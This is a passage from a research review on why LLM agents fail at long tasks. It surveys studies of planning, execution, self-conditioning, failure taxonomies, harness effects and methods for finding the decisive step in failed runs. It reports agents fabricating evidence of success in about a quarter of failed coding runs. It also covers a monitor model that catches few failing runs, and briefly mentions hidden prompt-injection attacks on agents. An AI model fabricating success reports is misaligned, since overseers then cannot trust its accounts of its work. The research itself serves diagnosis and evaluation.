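Researchers can remove planning more completely in an artificial task. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that pairs five-letter English words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives one or more words and only has to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. The words are the plan, and the dictionary contains all the knowledge the model needs.

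The experiment gave the models one word per turn and did not let them reason before answering. All but the two smallest of the main models tested got the first step right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time.

Small error rates can have this effect because they compound, as in the calculation for HORIZON's robot tasks. If every step has the same accuracy *a*, whatever happened before it, and the model never corrects an error, the chance of completing *n* steps is aⁿ. The length at which success falls to one half follows by taking logarithms:

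aⁿ = 0.5

n × ln a = ln 0.5

n = ln 0.5 / ln a

A model with an accuracy of 0.99 reaches that point after about 69 steps, and one with an accuracy of 0.999 reaches it after about 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point therefore makes the feasible task ten times as long. This explains the paper's title, because a benchmark of short tasks would show almost no progress between the two models, although the better one could complete far longer tasks.

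The calculation assumes that accuracy stays constant, but Sinha and colleagues found that it falls for models that answer without reasoning first. They rewrote the record of a model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They scored only the new update, so a model that correctly added a number to a wrong total still got credit. Accuracy fell somewhat even when the whole record was correct, which suggests that the length of the text is one cause. It fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. They call this second effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes after seeing its own.

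Larger models coped better with long tasks but not with past mistakes. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record of earlier turns was correct, but they got worse as the share of errors in it grew. The formula overestimates how far such models will get once they have made a mistake.

Reasoning before answering removed the effect. The accuracy of Qwen3 models in thinking mode stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this may be because the models were trained with rewards for success, or because their earlier reasoning is no longer in the text, so they work out each turn afresh. Reasoning also let models do more in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 could not add more than six numbers at once without it, while GPT-5 added 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy and Claude Sonnet 4, the next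 best, added 432. A model can in principle split up addition and do the parts in parallel, so these figures may overstate how much models can do in one turn when each step needs the result of the one before.

The other assumption, that errors are permanent, makes the formula too pessimistic for many real agents. The running-total task gives no error messages, but websites and command lines often do, which can help an agent notice and fix its mistakes. If an agent with a step accuracy of 0.99 fixed half of its errors before they did harm, its effective accuracy would be 0.995, and the task length at which it succeeds half the time would rise from 69 steps to about 138.

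These results weaken one argument for the planning view, which is that HORIZON's success rates fell faster than independent errors would predict. Self-conditioning produces the same kind of fall in a task that needs no planning. However, self-conditioning is a less likely explanation for GPT-5-mini's results, because GPT-5-mini is a reasoning model.

Sinha and colleagues accept that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. An agent that needed a running total could also write a short program to calculate it. The length of a task alone doesn't determine its difficulty either. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* used standard PDDL problems and found that models did equally well at writing plans for Logistics and Blocksworld, although the Logistics plans were the longest in the test. In the same study, models succeeded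 less often in every type of problem when they worked as agents than when they only had to write a plan, which fits the execution view.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

A similar argument arose over *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size could be increased. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with *n* disks needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero as the puzzles grew. In the Tower of Hanoi, they began to fail at about eight disks, which requires at least 255 moves.

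Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution algorithm in the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi and for a checker-swapping puzzle. The models failed at roughly the same puzzle sizes as before. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign that reasoning models are limited in following logical steps. Sinha and colleagues read the failures as errors of execution. They argue that the models must have known the correct plan because they followed it for many moves before going wrong.

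The algorithm test favours execution over planning as the bottleneck. If the models had lacked the method, supplying it should have helped, but it didn't. The test isolates execution less cleanly than the running total does, because the model still has to use the algorithm to find each move and keep track of the disks. A model might also have ignored the algorithm and tried its own approach.

Critics argued that the test itself caused many of the failures. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which one of its authors says was mostly written by Anthropic's Claude Opus, attributes them to limits on output length and puzzles that have no solution. It recommends distinguishing whether a model understands an algorithm from whether it can write out every move.

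The objection about length is sound for very large puzzles. The models could produce up to 64,000 tokens, the short pieces of text they read and write. A 15-disk puzzle needs 32,767 moves, which leaves about two tokens per move, too few to write one down. But an 8-disk puzzle leaves about 250 tokens per move, and the models already failed at that size. On 12 disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first wrong move before move 50, long before the list of moves could have filled the space. Shojaee and colleagues also report that models mostly stayed well below the limit and reasoned less as the puzzles neared the size at which the models' accuracy collapsed.

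The objection about unsolvable puzzles concerns River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also present. When the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, so a model's failure on those versions is not evidence about its reasoning or execution.

Smaller versions of River Crossing do have solutions, and the results on them are evidence against attributing all the failures to execution. With three pairs, the puzzle takes 11 moves, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong after about four. The same model almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the model had seen fewer River Crossing solutions in training because examples are rarer on the web. Small slips have little time to add up over four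 moves, so it is more likely that the model never had a workable plan.

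## The case that false beliefs, lost information and faulty software come first

An agent can plan sensibly, carry out each step correctly and still fail because it believed something untrue, as the per-night agent did when it misread the hotel's prices. With the same belief, a better planner would have picked the same hotel and a better executor would still have booked it. The same applies if the agent has lost track of the $900 limit, or if a bug in the scaffold has dropped half of the search results. On this view, improving the agent's planning or execution will help little until the information it works from is true and complete.

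### Three timestamps in a failed run

Most of the evidence for this view comes from the coding study that Zhao and colleagues published in July 2026. They ran seven models from 2025 in each of three scaffolds (MiniSWE, OpenHands and Terminus2). The final data cover 89 Terminal-Bench tasks and include 1,184 failed runs. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels for each run, and two people then read the whole run and made the final decision on every label.

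In each failed run, the annotators marked the decisive error, the lock-in after which the agent never recovered, and the first output that showed something was wrong. When GPT-5 built a website in the wrong folder, these came at steps 2, 6 and 23.

In half of the failed runs, the agent had made the decisive error by step 7 and the outcome was settled by about step 12. Among the runs that showed any visible sign of trouble, half had shown it by about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps, which means many agents kept working for some time after the outcome was settled.

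Agents usually had less time to recover than the gap between the two medians, steps 7 and 12, suggests. In 39% of failed runs, lock-in came at the same step as the decisive error, and the median gap within a run was one step. The medians differ by more than that because of a minority of runs, including 239 that stayed recoverable for more than ten steps. Lock-in is also judged in hindsight. It means that the agent did not recover, and a person who pointed out the mistake at step 13 might still have saved the run.

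The planning view also predicts early errors, so their timing alone does not favour either view, and the reasons for the errors matter more.

### What caused the decisive errors

Zhao and colleagues sorted the causes into three groups. In "epistemic" errors, the agent had the information it needed, or could easily have got it, but ignored, forgot or misread it. Competence errors come from missing knowledge or ability, and environment errors come from outside obstacles.

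| Group | Cause of the decisive error | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic (57.9%) | Acting on an unverified assumption | 30.7% |
| | Ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| | Misreading output or an error message | 4.4% |
| | Continuing despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| | Acting before basic checks | 3.7% |
| Competence (32.8%) | Lacking knowledge of the subject or tool | 24.0% |
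| | Choosing a reasonable strategy but executing it badly | 8.8% |
| Environment (9.4%) | Meeting an outside obstacle | 8.8% |
| | Other | 0.6% |

One agent, running on Gemini, had to create a shared folder and set its permissions. It used `sudo`, a command for acting as the administrator, and got the message "sudo: not found". This means only that the program is not installed, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission and built the folder somewhere else. The new folder belonged to the administrator account, so the agent probably had full permission all along. Its later steps made sense given its mistaken belief, and it ended up setting the right permissions on a folder in the wrong place.

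Epistemic errors were the largest group in all 21 combinations of model and scaffold, with shares from 44% to 80%. Only 8.8% of the decisive errors were reasonable strategies carried out badly, so these results give the execution view little support. Some of the knowledge gaps, such as not knowing a tool's options, would probably also count as execution errors.

The scheme has no category for a bad plan, so it cannot show how often the plan was at fault. HORIZON's judge could label a wrong command option as a planning error, whereas these annotators had to find another label even for steps in an impossible order. Much of the disagreement between the two studies may come from their different categories.

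The labels look fairly reliable. The annotators agreed closely on root causes (κ = 0.83), although both started from the same machine-written draft, which may have raised their agreement. The sample is a bigger concern for estimating how often software fails. Of 5,040 planned runs, 1,197 ended abnormally or never finished, mostly because of problems with the infrastructure or the test software. Zhao and colleagues excluded these runs because they wanted to study the agents' behaviour. Their 9.4% figure for environment errors therefore understates how often the surrounding system stops an agent.

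### Whether an unchecked assumption is a planning error

A defender of the planning view could attribute many of these failures to poor planning. A plan can include checks as well as actions, and a better plan for the website task would have included a command to print the current folder. If every unverified assumption and skipped check counts as a planning error, planning accounts for 34.4% of the decisive errors. The total rises to 49.3% if forgotten requirements also count, on the grounds that a good plan covers every requirement. Planning's share of these failures therefore ranges from almost nothing to about half, depending on how planning errors are defined.

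The broad definition covers too much, because every action depends on countless assumptions and an agent that checked them all would never finish. Leaving out a check is a flaw in the plan only if the agent had some reason to doubt the assumption, or if checking would have taken little effort compared with the harm of being wrong. The website case is arguable on this test. A command to change folders normally prints nothing when it works, so the agent had no reason to doubt that it had worked, but one short command would have revealed the problem and saved the entire run. In the `sudo` case, the agent had a clue and drew the wrong conclusion from it, so the fault lies in how it read the evidence.

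Better plans also don't help if the agent misreads what its checks return. *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that had to find the source of 335 recorded failures in telecom, banking and online-market systems. A controller agent decides what to investigate, and an executor agent writes and runs the code. The best of the five models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got the component, time and reason all correct in 12.5% of cases. Across all five models' 1,675 runs, the controller misinterpreted the data it received in 71.2% of runs. The agents skipped a relevant component or measurement in 63.9% of runs, which looks more like a planning error.

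To fix the skipping, Kim and colleagues then gave Claude Sonnet 4 a template that required a hypothesis for each type of measurement, in effect a more thorough plan of investigation. On 70 banking tasks, the agent looked at data it had previously ignored, but it misread the data about as often as before and did not find the true cause meaningfully more often. When another prompt described the common mistakes, the agent mentioned the warnings in its reasoning but still made the mistakes.

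This supports the false-belief view, but the test used Claude Sonnet 4, which had the lowest accuracy of the five models and had faulty code in 65.5% of its runs. A better plan might have helped an agent with fewer other problems.

### Recovery, and a monitor that reads partial runs

False beliefs would do less harm if agents corrected them when contrary evidence appeared. In Terminal-Bench, 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed runs contained a visible error signal. But agents responded to at least one such signal in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed runs before lock-in. Zhao and colleagues conclude that recovery depends more on acting on a signal than on receiving one.

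The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. In many failed runs, the first signal came only after lock-in, so the agent had no chance to respond in time. A successful run never locks in, so its agent can respond at any time.

Agents often seem to have held on to a wrong diagnosis after lock-in. Only 18% of failed runs stopped soon afterwards. In 24%, the agent noticed a problem but kept repairing the wrong thing, and these runs took 39% of all steps after lock-in. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, and failed ones took 12. In 26% of failed runs, the agent made up evidence of success. This usually resulted from the failure rather than causing it, since 84% of the fabrication began at or after lock-in.

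Zhao and colleagues also tested whether another model could catch a failing run in progress. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the opening part of a run, without knowing how it ended, and judged whether the run had already locked in. The test used 2,659 of these partial runs, cut from 300 failed and 300 successful runs.

The monitor's alarms were right 82% of the time, but it caught only 18.2% of locked-in runs when given just the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the main requirements. It flagged at most 8.7% of failures before lock-in. Adding the requirements raised its detection of ignored requirements from 3% to 22% and of false assumptions from 15% to 32%.

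The weak results make sense if false beliefs are the main problem. A monitor that reads the same record as the agent sees the same empty output after the failed command, so it has little basis for interpreting that output differently. A monitor that could run its own commands might do better, because it could check the current folder.

### Missed stopping conditions and weak verification

Other studies classify failures with the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues introduced in 2025. It has 14 types of failure in three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and verification of the result. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes the current data set as 1,642 runs from seven agent frameworks, labelled by a language model. An earlier version covered a little over 200 runs. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) attributes 41.77% of failures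 to design, 36.94% to misalignment and 21.30% to verification, but *Maat* (2026) notes that the percentages changed in the latest revision.

In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) applied MAST to 310 runs of three models on ITBench, a benchmark of IT operations. The agents had to diagnose outages in cloud software. Incorrect verification, in which the agent wrongly accepts its own result, was the best predictor of failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives the rates for the same models.

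| | Gemini-3-Flash | Kimi-K2 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average recall (share of true causes found) | 75.5% | 28.6% | 12.4% |
| Types of failure per failed run | 2.6 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Incorrect verification in failed runs | 66% | 83% | 94% |
| Incorrect verification in successful runs | 14% | 43% | 50% |

Part of this pattern follows from the definitions. An agent that submits a wrong diagnosis has nearly always accepted that diagnosis first, so a failed run tends to get the verification label whatever led to the wrong answer. The label shows that the agent held a false belief at the end, but not that the belief came before other errors. Sebin and colleagues also list incorrect verification as fatal in one place and recoverable in another.

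Kimi-K2 also made mistakes about when to stop. Sebin and colleagues report increases of 46% in stopping too early and 43% in failing to recognise the conditions for stopping. They recommend that developers put the stopping rule and a detector for repeated actions in the scaffold, and accept a diagnosis only when a tool confirms it. Repetition alone is a poor warning sign, since an engineer may have good reason to query the same measurement several times, and more than 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs contained repetition.

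Lost information mattered mostly for the weakest model. GPT-OSS-120B lost the history of its conversation in 24% of runs, compared with 7% for Kimi-K2 and none for Gemini-3-Flash. HORIZON similarly found that memory limits were a serious problem only for GPT-5-mini.

One ITBench result supports the execution view instead. In 92% of Kimi-K2's failures, its actions did not match its reasoning. It often identified the right next step, then ran an irrelevant or redundant command. The mismatch appeared in 94% of GPT-OSS-120B's runs but only 31% of Gemini-3-Flash's, which fits the earlier evidence that execution holds back weaker models most.

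### Information lost between agents

When several agents share a task, each may act reasonably on an incomplete message from another. Kim and colleagues studied a controller and an executor that exchanged only plain-language summaries. In 18.8% of steps, the executor's code did not do what the controller had intended. The controller could not detect these mismatches because it could not see the code.

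Kim and colleagues changed the messages but not the models. The executor now returned its code and full output, including errors, and the controller passed on its full analysis and the overall goal. Communication failures fell by about 14 percentage points for GPT-5 mini and 15 for Claude Sonnet 4. But most of the failures had other causes, and fully correct diagnoses rose only from 0 to 2 of 41 banking cases for GPT-5 mini and from 1 to 3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

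Kim and colleagues attribute the most common errors to the agent design that all five models shared, because the models misread data at similar rates. But the models also worked on the same tasks and data, and they may all be weak at reading that data.

How agents share information also affects which failures can occur. MAST is based on systems whose agents share a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that each keep private records, and identifies failures that MAST does not include. Some of the failures in MAST, such as a lost conversation history, do not arise among these agents.

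### Changing the environment and keeping the agent

*Aegis* tests this more directly by keeping the agents the same and changing only what the tools did and returned. It studied GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3 on airline bookings, retail orders, file handling, customer records and medical records.

The medical tasks are the clearest case. By default, the tool for fetching a patient's records returned only some of them. The agents often didn't realise that any were missing and carried out the rest of the task on incomplete data. GPT-4.1 failed 10 of 30 tasks because it had not found all the information. After the researchers added a message stating how many records existed and how many the agent had retrieved, these failures fell to zero. Four runs then failed because the extra records used up the agent's text allowance, but total failures still fell from 11 to 5.

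Agents often lost track of which folder they were in, much like the GPT-5 agent that built its website in the wrong place. A similar change, having the tool confirm the new folder each time the agent switched folders, reduced GPT-4.1's failures of this type from three to one.

In other runs, the agent had all the information it needed but used it wrongly, for example by miscalculating an average. When the researchers gave the model the same calculation with only the relevant numbers, it consistently got the answer right. They conclude that irrelevant text had distracted it.

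Across all five types of task, GPT-4.1's failures fell from 53 to 32 out of 150. This drop is weaker evidence for the false-belief view than the medical result, because some of the changes did part of the agent's work. The changed tools sorted products by price, checked whether the airline's rules allowed a change, and sometimes ran the likely next action in advance. The researchers had also based the changes on failures on these same tasks. Averaged over the three models, the improvement was 11.8% on these tasks and 7.0% on new ones.

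### Bugs in agent software

Sometimes an agent fails because of faulty software rather than the model. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) analysed 385 software faults from 40 public code repositories for agent systems. The largest group, 155 faults, concerned infrastructure and reliability. Another 86 concerned the agent's reasoning and control, 67 its context and memory, and 62 its tools and connections to other services. The most common root causes were mismatched data formats (28.0%) and changes in software the system depended on (21.9%).

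An evaluator could easily mistake the effects of some of these bugs for bad planning, such as planning redundant steps or forgetting the goal. In the Agno framework, a mismatch with the model provider's interface made the agent run tools more often than necessary. A wrong setting in Langflow caused duplicate tool calls, and faulty stopping logic in Microsoft's AutoGen kept an agent running. Bugs can also create false beliefs. The data platform MindsDB failed to report errors from a deletion, so an agent using it could reasonably have believed that the data was gone.

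These figures are counts of bug reports, not failed runs, so they don't measure the share of agent failures caused by software. Many of the faults would never appear in an evaluation, because they stop the system from being installed or affect only its documentation or display. Developers are also more likely to report and fix a crash than a poor decision by the model. Only 24 of the faults showed up as odd behaviour by the agent, and half of those came from problems in how the software tracked the agent's state.

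### One model with two harnesses

Even a scaffold with no bugs can change an agent's score. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 19% of tasks with MiniSWE and 40% with Terminus2. A September 2026 result shows a similar effect in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses, or scaffolds, on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan a way to reach it. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense long conversations.

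| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9%. When both runs used maximum effort, the difference was about 36 points. Astra did far better with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with maximum reasoning and only its own notes. An evaluator who saw only the Standard results might have concluded that Astra could not plan well enough for the remaining games, but the same model solved nearly all of them when it kept more of its earlier work.

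This is strong evidence that lost information can limit a capable agent, though it doesn't rule out planning errors. The hidden reasoning probably contains plans as well as facts about the game, so the adapter may help because the model doesn't have to plan again at each turn. Under the Standard harness, the model decides what to write down, and leaving out something important is arguably the model's own mistake. ARC Prize takes a similar position, and expects a future general AI to solve the games under the Standard conditions.

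Other teams have reported gains from changing the system around a model. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.16% for that model on ARC-AGI-3, and NVIDIA claims that its agent system, AVO, raised the model's score from 30% to 100%. AVO also manages tools, feedback and recovery, so its result is weaker evidence about memory in particular.

Better models also make a large difference when the harness stays the same. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with the Standard harness, 55 points below Astra. That gap is larger than the gain Astra got from the adapter, although Astra had only 37 points left to gain.

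## How to tell a planning error from an execution error

Most of the evidence on where failures begin comes from people or language models reading failed runs and labelling what went wrong. Researchers then count the labels. The counts depend on how the categories are defined and whether the labeller picked the right step. Researchers can test whether a suspected step caused the failure by correcting it and letting the agent continue from there, but few studies have done so.

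### One failed run under six schemes

Suppose the scaffold stops the flight-first agent after 20 steps in each run. At step 1, the agent plans to buy the best flight and then spend what is left on a hotel. It searches for flights at step 2 and buys the $640 ticket at step 3. At step 4, it searches for a hotel that costs at most $260 for the stay and finds none, because the cheapest costs $300. It repeats that search until the scaffold stops it at step 20.

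HORIZON's judge would probably call this a sub-plan error, because the agent put its steps in a bad order. Zhao and colleagues have no label for a bad plan, so their annotators might choose "acting before basic checks", which belongs to their epistemic group.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) marks 841 errors in 148 runs by agents that answered research questions or fixed software bugs. It sorts them into reasoning errors, system execution errors, and planning and coordination errors. Repeated tool calls count as planning errors, under the label "resource abuse". No label describes steps in the wrong order, so the early purchase would probably be labelled a "task orchestration error", which is also a planning error. The annotators marked every error in a run, 5.7 on average, rather than a single decisive one.

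*UniACE* (Zhu, Li et al., 2026), a framework for running several benchmarks in one scaffold, divides failures into decision-level and execution-level. The execution-level group contains timeouts, exhausted step limits and context overflow, in which the record of the run becomes too long for the model to read. The flight-first agent used up its steps, so a classifier could label its failure execution-level.

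AgentRx, a debugging tool from Microsoft, sorts failures into nine categories, which it does not group further. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* defines "intent–plan misalignment" as misreading the user's goal or constraints and planning wrongly, and "plan adherence failure" as skipping required steps or adding unplanned ones. AgentScope, a tool that Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Diagnosing with Insights*, sorts failures into reasoning, control flow and action, with no category for planning.

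| Scheme | Likely label for the run | Group |
|---|---|---|
| HORIZON | Sub-plan error | Planning |
| Zhao and colleagues | Acting before basic checks | Epistemic |
| TRAIL | Task orchestration error, resource abuse | Planning and coordination |
| AgentRx | Intent–plan misalignment | – |
| AgentScope | Insufficient context | Reasoning |
| UniACE | Iteration limit exceeded | Execution-level |

A labeller could defend other choices. UniACE also has a decision-level category, "reasoning deficit", which would fit the early purchase, and AgentScope has a "step loop" label for the repeated searches. But the same 20 steps can count toward planning errors in one study and execution errors in another.

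The word "execution" causes the most confusion. TRAIL uses "system execution errors" to mean faults such as missing passwords, rate limits and timeouts. These were rare, but the agents may still have carried out many steps badly, because TRAIL counts badly formatted output as a reasoning error. Formatting errors and ignored instructions together made up 42% of all errors. TRAIL also counts choosing the wrong tool as a reasoning error, whereas HORIZON counts a wrong action as a planning error.

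### How definitions change the totals

UniACE's results show how much this can change the totals. "Reasoning deficit" was the most common label for three of the four models whose failures Zhu and colleagues broke down, accounting for 49% to 72% of each model's failures. The decision-level group also includes faulty tool calls and parsing failures, in which the scaffold cannot read the model's output.

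If execution means turning a chosen step into a working command, then parsing failures and faulty tool calls are execution errors, but running out of steps is not. Regrouping the labels this way changes which of two models looks worse at execution. The ranges below allow for small categories that have no separate figure.

| Share of failures that count as "execution" | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
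|---|---|---|
| UniACE's grouping (step limits, timeouts, overflow) | 32–38% | 25–30% |
| Faulty commands (parsing failures, faulty tool calls) | 13–18% | 38–44% |

GPT-5-mini has a larger share of execution failures than DeepSeek-V3.2 under UniACE's grouping, but under the other grouping DeepSeek-V3.2's share is at least twice GPT-5-mini's. The models' behavior is the same in both cases. A language model assigned the original labels, so they contain errors, but better labelling would not remove the reversal.

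Much of the dispute between the planning and execution views comes from definitions of this kind. We can't tell whether the percentages from HORIZON and from Zhao and colleagues conflict until someone labels the same runs under both schemes.

The mix of tasks also affects the totals. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) give an example from agent security in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. They examined 24,000 runs, with a hidden attack in half of the tasks, and asked how the successful attacks had reached the agent. In the tasks they could classify, 84.9% of the successful attacks had come through the responses of online services. However, 84.6% of the tasks delivered their attack that way, so the high share does not by itself show that agents handle those responses badly. After adjustment for the type of attack and of unsafe behaviour, the odds of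 success were 1.15 times as high for service responses as for local files, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data could not show a difference in either direction. A high share of planning errors may similarly reflect a benchmark with many tasks that demand planning.

### Searching for the decisive step

Before naming the cause of a failure, a labeller has to find the step where it happened. *Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which several agents had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. At step 12, one agent retrieved a ranking table. At step 16, another compared the two lists but left out *Demon Slayer*, which was tenth in the table, and included the film just below it. At step 19, the system answered five instead of six. The mistake became visible at step 19, but the decisive error was at step 16, because the table from step 12 was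 correct.

This run comes from Who&When, the dataset published with *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* It contains 184 failed runs, in which people marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. The paper also introduced three ways for a language model to search a run.

The simplest method is to give the judge the whole trace and ask which agent caused the failure and at which step. The judge can see how the run ended, but it has to assess every step at once.

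In the step-by-step strategy, the judge reads the run from the beginning, decides after each step whether the decisive error has occurred, and stops once it decides that it has. Because it has not read the rest of the run, it may stop at a mistake that the agent later corrected.

In a binary search, the judge decides which half of the trace contains the error, then divides that half again, and so on until one step is left. A run of 64 steps takes six decisions. An early mistake is serious because the judge never looks at the discarded half again. In the 20-step flight-first run, the second half contains only failed hotel searches. A judge that mistook those failures for the original error would discard the first half, where the agent wrote its plan and bought the ticket.

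### Constraint checks and dependency graphs

AgentRx gives the judge, a language model, more than the raw trace. It first converts the logs into a common format, then generates rules from the tool descriptions and from the policies the agent must follow, such as a ban on deleting data without the user's confirmation. A checker applies each rule only where its condition holds, so the deletion rule applies only to steps that delete something. The checker records each violation with the evidence for it. The judge uses this record to choose the critical failure step, which AgentRx defines as the first error the run could not recover from.

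Microsoft tested AgentRx on 115 human-annotated failed runs from customer service, incident management, and open-ended web and file tasks. AgentRx found the critical step 23.6 percentage points more often than prompting a model directly did. Microsoft also reports a 22.9% improvement in naming the root cause, but its announcement calls only the first figure an absolute gain.

Rules like these catch execution errors better than planning errors. A program can easily check that a tool call has all its arguments, but the purchase of the $640 ticket was a valid call to the right tool. Only a rule such as "do not pay until the total is known" would catch it, and writing such a rule for every task would require working out much of a sound plan first.

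DeFA, the method Deng and colleagues propose, instead follows information through the run. It first links each request to its result and each instruction to the step that carried it out. It then adds links wherever a later step used something from an earlier one, such as a price or a conclusion. It divides long runs into segments, and the judge reads one segment in full alongside summaries of the others.

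With these links in place, a language model marks the steps that may have broken the task's requirements. It traces where each suspect step got its information and whether later steps relied on the result, made the problem worse or corrected it. A final judge then picks the decisive step by considering whether a correct alternative was available then and whether taking it would have turned the failure into a success. For the film count, the links run from step 12 to step 16 to step 19, and comparing the table with the lists shows that the error entered at step 16.

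The links between suspect steps matter more than the list of steps itself. When Deng and colleagues gave the final judge the same suspect steps without the links between them, the share of decisive steps it found fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. In about 17% of runs, the list didn't include the decisive step, so improving only the final judge would not have helped in those runs.

### How often the methods find the right step

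Deng and colleagues tested these methods on all of Who&When and on 300 text-only runs from Who&When Pro, which another team released in July 2026. They used three judge models from 2026 (GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max), and the table gives the range across them.

| Method | Who&When: agent | Who&When: step | Pro: agent | Pro: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace | 62.0–62.5% | 14.7–17.9% | 67.4–71.9% | 68.3–71.7% |
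| Step by step | 41.3–46.7% | 22.3–27.2% | 66.3–75.3% | 66.0–71.7% |
| Binary search | 54.9–64.1% | 31.5–37.5% | 56.2–68.5% | 64.3–70.3% |
| AgentRx | 49.5–59.8% | 35.9–39.7% | 59.6–67.4% | 63.7–69.0% |
| DeFA | 68.5–72.3% | 48.9–52.7% | 75.3–85.4% | 76.3–80.3% |

On the older dataset, judges named the right agent far more often than the right step. Naming the agent is easier because a system has only a few, but it is less useful for telling planning errors from execution errors, since the same agent may both write the plan and carry it out. Judges that read the whole trace found the exact step less than a fifth of the time. They came within three steps of it in 61% to 73% of runs, but a plan and the action that followed it can be that close together.

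The much higher step scores on Pro are probably due in large part to its design. Its runs average only 7.5 steps. Its 12,326 labels come from replaying the start of a run, inserting one error and labelling the run with that error, so they do not depend on anyone's interpretation of a failure. But an inserted error may be more obvious than one an agent makes by itself, and a run with one inserted error may be simpler than a natural failure with several. The agent figures for Pro also cover only 89 runs from multi-agent systems.

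AgentRx did no better than the simple strategies on Pro. Its advantage may depend on the detailed policies and tool descriptions in the customer-service tasks it was partly built for. Deng and colleagues ran every competing method themselves, so another team needs to confirm the size of DeFA's lead.

Naming the type of error proved harder than finding it. The correct label is known for the 300 Pro runs because the researchers inserted the errors. On these runs, the three simple strategies chose the right category 24% to 28% of the time, and DeFA 34% to 41%. This is a problem for any count of planning errors that relies on a judge. HORIZON's judge agreed closely with a human annotator, but both could be wrong about the cause.

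In 2025, models used as judges struggled to identify some types of planning error. TRAIL scored them by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of errors a judge found with the share of its findings that were correct. Nearly all the judges scored zero on context-handling failures, which TRAIL classes as planning errors, and most scored 0.08 or less on task orchestration. Some did better on goal deviation, another planning label, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.70 on it.

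### Long logs and hidden reasoning

Accuracy drops on longer runs, which matter most to the dispute about long tasks. On Who&When runs of 33 to 130 steps, DeFA found the decisive step only 17.2% of the time, and the other methods did worse.

Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, suggest that judges settle on a plausible cause before they have read enough of the log. The researchers assembled 50 failed runs with a median length of 286,000 tokens and had people mark the cause of each. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.471 in a single pass. When asked over three further turns to challenge its answer and look for evidence it had not read, it scored 0.608. When asked only to reconsider, it scored 0.479. GPT-5.5, however, rose from 0.356 to 0.569 under either instruction.

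More attempts sometimes made scores worse. On TRAIL, a majority vote over four independent answers lowered Opus 4.8's score from 0.482 to 0.430. On the short runs of Who&When, where the judge had already read almost everything, further questioning lowered GPT-5.5's score from 0.516 to 0.437.

A judge may also blame the agent for a fault in the test. In some of the 50 runs, the benchmark itself caused the failure, for example because its grader did not match the instructions. Opus 4.8 recognised only 5% of these cases on its first pass and half after one more turn. An evaluator who stops at the first answer could therefore count broken tests as agent errors.

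Raj and colleagues note that many commercial models hide their reasoning, so the true mistake may be missing from the log that people outside the company can read. This affects planning errors more than execution errors. The log shows a wrong command as it was sent, but if a model chooses a bad order of steps in its hidden reasoning, an observer may see only the first purchase.

### Correcting one step and running the agent again

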